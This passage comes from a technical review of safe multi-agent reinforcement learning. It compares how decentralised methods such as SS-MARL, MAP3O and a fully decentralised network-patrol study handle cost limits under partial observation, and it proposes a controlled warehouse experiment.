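| MAPPO-Lagrangian, second decentralised version | Local | 21.8 |
| Ying and colleagues' method | Neighbourhood | 4.9 |

Giving MAPPO-Lagrangian local instead of global information raised its figure by about 35% in one version and more than tripled it in the other. But the method designed for neighbourhood information had the lowest figure, which suggests that the algorithm's design mattered at least as much as the amount of information. These figures may not measure harm, because the ten-piston task may use the same kind of exploration limit as the larger piston test.

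### Larger teams and memory

In SS-MARL, Du and colleagues address a different change between training and deployment by training policies in small teams and then running them in larger ones. The policies can run in larger teams because the network that combines messages accepts any number of neighbours. Du and colleagues aim to keep both the policies used during training and the final policy safe.

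A larger team may break a limit even if every agent behaves exactly as before. Suppose three robots share a room, and each pair has a 0.1% chance of colliding per trip. Each robot can collide with two others, so it expects 0.002 collisions per trip. With twelve robots in the same room, each can collide with eleven others, and the expected number rises to 0.011. A limit of 0.005 would hold in training with three robots and fail in deployment with twelve. If the room grows with the team, as in Def-MARL's test with 512 agents, the number of nearby robots stays about the same, so a test on larger teams is hard to interpret without knowing the density. SS-MARL's agents also keep exchanging messages, so success in a larger team would not show that they could stay within their limits without communicating.

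Memory is another possible substitute for communication. MAP3O gives agents memory and extends P3O, a single-agent method by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), to teams. P3O charges a fixed price $w$ for each unit of cost above the limit and nothing for cost below it. In its ideal form, the agent maximises

$$J(\pi)-w\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

In the example with a fast and a slow route, a robot that takes the fast route with probability $p$ earns $6+4p$ points. In the penalised problem, any penalty weight above 4 makes exactly $p=0.25$ the best choice. A fixed penalty on every scrape cannot single out that value. Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove that a finite penalty weight is enough for the penalised problem to have the same solution as the original one.

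The idea also helps with the two robots that should take turns. If each robot is penalised at a rate above 1 for going more than half the time, the best independent policies stay within the limits and achieve a reward of 0.5. The penalised value equals the best feasible reward, so the gap of 0.5 that makes multipliers fail does not appear. Training may still fail to find those policies, and nobody knows in advance how high the penalty rate has to be.

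Zhang, Shen and colleagues report that P3O earned more reward and stayed within limits better than earlier methods in simulated locomotion tasks. Because the whole algorithm differs between the methods, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of memory. Measuring that effect would require training the same agents with and without memory, as in the single-agent grid experiment.

### Agents that share nothing

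Theodore Rogalski and Shirantha Welikala removed all sharing between agents in *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks*. Four agents patrol networks of 50, 100 or 200 nodes, with 8 to 32 targets that need regular visits. A target's uncertainty rises by 1 at each step without a visit and falls by 1 while an agent is there.

Each agent sees its own node and the adjacent ones. It keeps a map of what it saw last and trains a network to estimate the rest. A safety filter then blocks moves to nodes whose estimated uncertainty is less than 90% of the highest estimate. If no moves remain, the agent goes to the most uncertain node within reach.

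Rogalski and Welikala compared these agents with a trained central version, a rule that sees the whole network, and agents that move at random.

| Controller | Average uncertainty | Longest time without a visit (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that sees everything | 1,128 | 277 |
| Central version | 2,357 | 322 |
| No sharing | 1,736 | 1,177 |
| No sharing, no filter | 3,006 | Maximum recorded |
| Random moves | 3,006 | Maximum recorded |

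The agents that shared nothing had 26% lower average uncertainty than the central version, but their longest gap between visits to a target was nearly four times as long. Rogalski and Welikala suggest that these agents concentrate on their own surroundings. An operator who set a limit on average uncertainty would prefer them, while one who set a limit on the longest gap would prefer the central version.

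A central controller could always copy what the separate agents do, so its higher uncertainty must come from its design or training. The separate agents' better average therefore does not mean that sharing observations does harm. Rogalski and Welikala also trained the central controller with one seed, compared with three for the separate agents, because it took about five times as long to train.

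The visit times also need careful interpretation. The runs lasted 500 steps, so a gap of 1,177 steps is possible only if the count continued from one run to the next. The recorded maximum of 5,001 for random moves fits a count that continued through ten runs.

The filter clearly improved the patrol, but the study does not test whether agents respect a limit. Its stated aim is to keep every target's uncertainty below the number of steps in a run. Uncertainty stops rising at 100, so no policy could break that limit in a 500-step run. A threshold of 50 would have tested this, and the study could then have reported the share of targets that exceeded it.

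### Finding, keeping and missing a feasible policy

The table sorts the experiments by whether the limit held and what that implies about local policies. It includes Def-MARL, the one case here in which the experimenters withheld information only after training.

| Experiment | What the agents lacked | Limit | Reward | Feasible local policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co2PO, two walking tasks | Messages | Held on average | About 7% lower | Existed, and training found it |
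| Co2PO, navigation | Messages | Broken with and without them | Higher | Not found, and may not exist |
| Scal-MAPPO-L | Information from distant agents | Reported as met | Near MAPPO-Lagrangian's at $k\ge3$ on some tasks | Reported as found, perhaps with the whole team in view |
| Def-MARL | One shared number, after training | Almost as many agents safe | Slightly better | Worked without that number |
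| Network patrol | All communication | Impossible to break | Better average, longer absences | Not tested |

In every case where the limit held and only the reward fell, the agents shared a body. SafeDiSTL's transport test used separate robots but barely limited what they could see, so it does not show whether limits hold when separate robots have a restricted view. In the navigation tasks, which have separate bodies and a demanding limit, the agents exceeded the limit regardless of what they shared.

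All the comparisons in the table used simulations. Most report averages, and Patel and Truong also average each step's cost over the agents, so a dangerous robot could go unnoticed in the navigation tasks. The researchers also chose the limits themselves. Gu and colleagues set much stricter limits in their main walking tasks than Patel and Truong did. A method can therefore meet one paper's limit with a cost that would exceed another's, although the tasks and their hazards differ too.

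### The missing comparison

None of these experiments changes only what agents share in a task where the hidden information matters for safety. A suitable experiment could use the warehouse, with several robots crossing blind corners, each with its own limit on collisions. Separate teams would train with the same algorithm and the same amount of experience. One team would see the full state. In two others, each robot would see only its own surroundings, and only one of these teams could exchange messages. Later tests could add teams with memory or a shared random seed. A team that sees nothing would show how much reward robots can earn without observations.

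*SMACv2* gradually varies how much agents can see. The first agent to see an enemy can keep seeing it, but for each other agent, a random draw decides whether that enemy is visible for the rest of the episode. Lowering the probability that it is visible hides more enemies from these agents. In the warehouse, the same rule could hide other robots.

Agents with a partial view may need a different network from agents with a full view. *MEAL* (2025) tested three algorithms on a cooking game with no cost limits. Agents delivered less soup when they saw only a window around themselves. Switching them from a plain network to a convolutional one, which is designed for images and grids, recovered most of the loss and on one level raised deliveries above those of agents with a full view. Convolutional networks had made agents with a full view perform worse. An experimenter who used the same network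 for both could therefore mistake a poor choice of network for the effect of limited sight.

How well an agent cooperates can also depend on what its partners see. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) trained agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, again without cost limits. In one comparison, the agents trained and acted with a full view, but their partners in the test had partial views. The full view made no significant difference to the paper's own method, and two other methods did worse with it. Partners with partial views may search or wait when they are uncertain, which agents trained only with fully sighted partners had not learned to expect. In the warehouse, a robot trained among robots with full views might likewise misjudge what a robot that cannot see around a corner will do there.

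After training, the experimenter should also take the team that trained with shared observations and remove those observations without retraining. Ying and colleagues describe a simple way to do this, developed for their theory, which keeps an agent's policy but replaces the states of distant agents with fixed values. Comparing this team with one that trained without shared observations would distinguish the harm of suddenly losing them from the harm of never having had them.

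The results should include each robot's own cost and the share of episodes in which any robot exceeds its limit. The experiments also need more seeds. If average costs vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 6, roughly as Co2PO's did, three seeds give a 95% confidence interval of about ±15, and twenty seeds reduce it to about ±3.

At least one version of the task should be small enough to solve exactly, as the seven-by-seven grid nearly was for one agent. The experimenter could then check whether any set of local policies meets the limit. If one does and training doesn't find it, a better algorithm might solve the problem. If none does, the operator has to let the robots share more information, change the warehouse or accept a looser limit.
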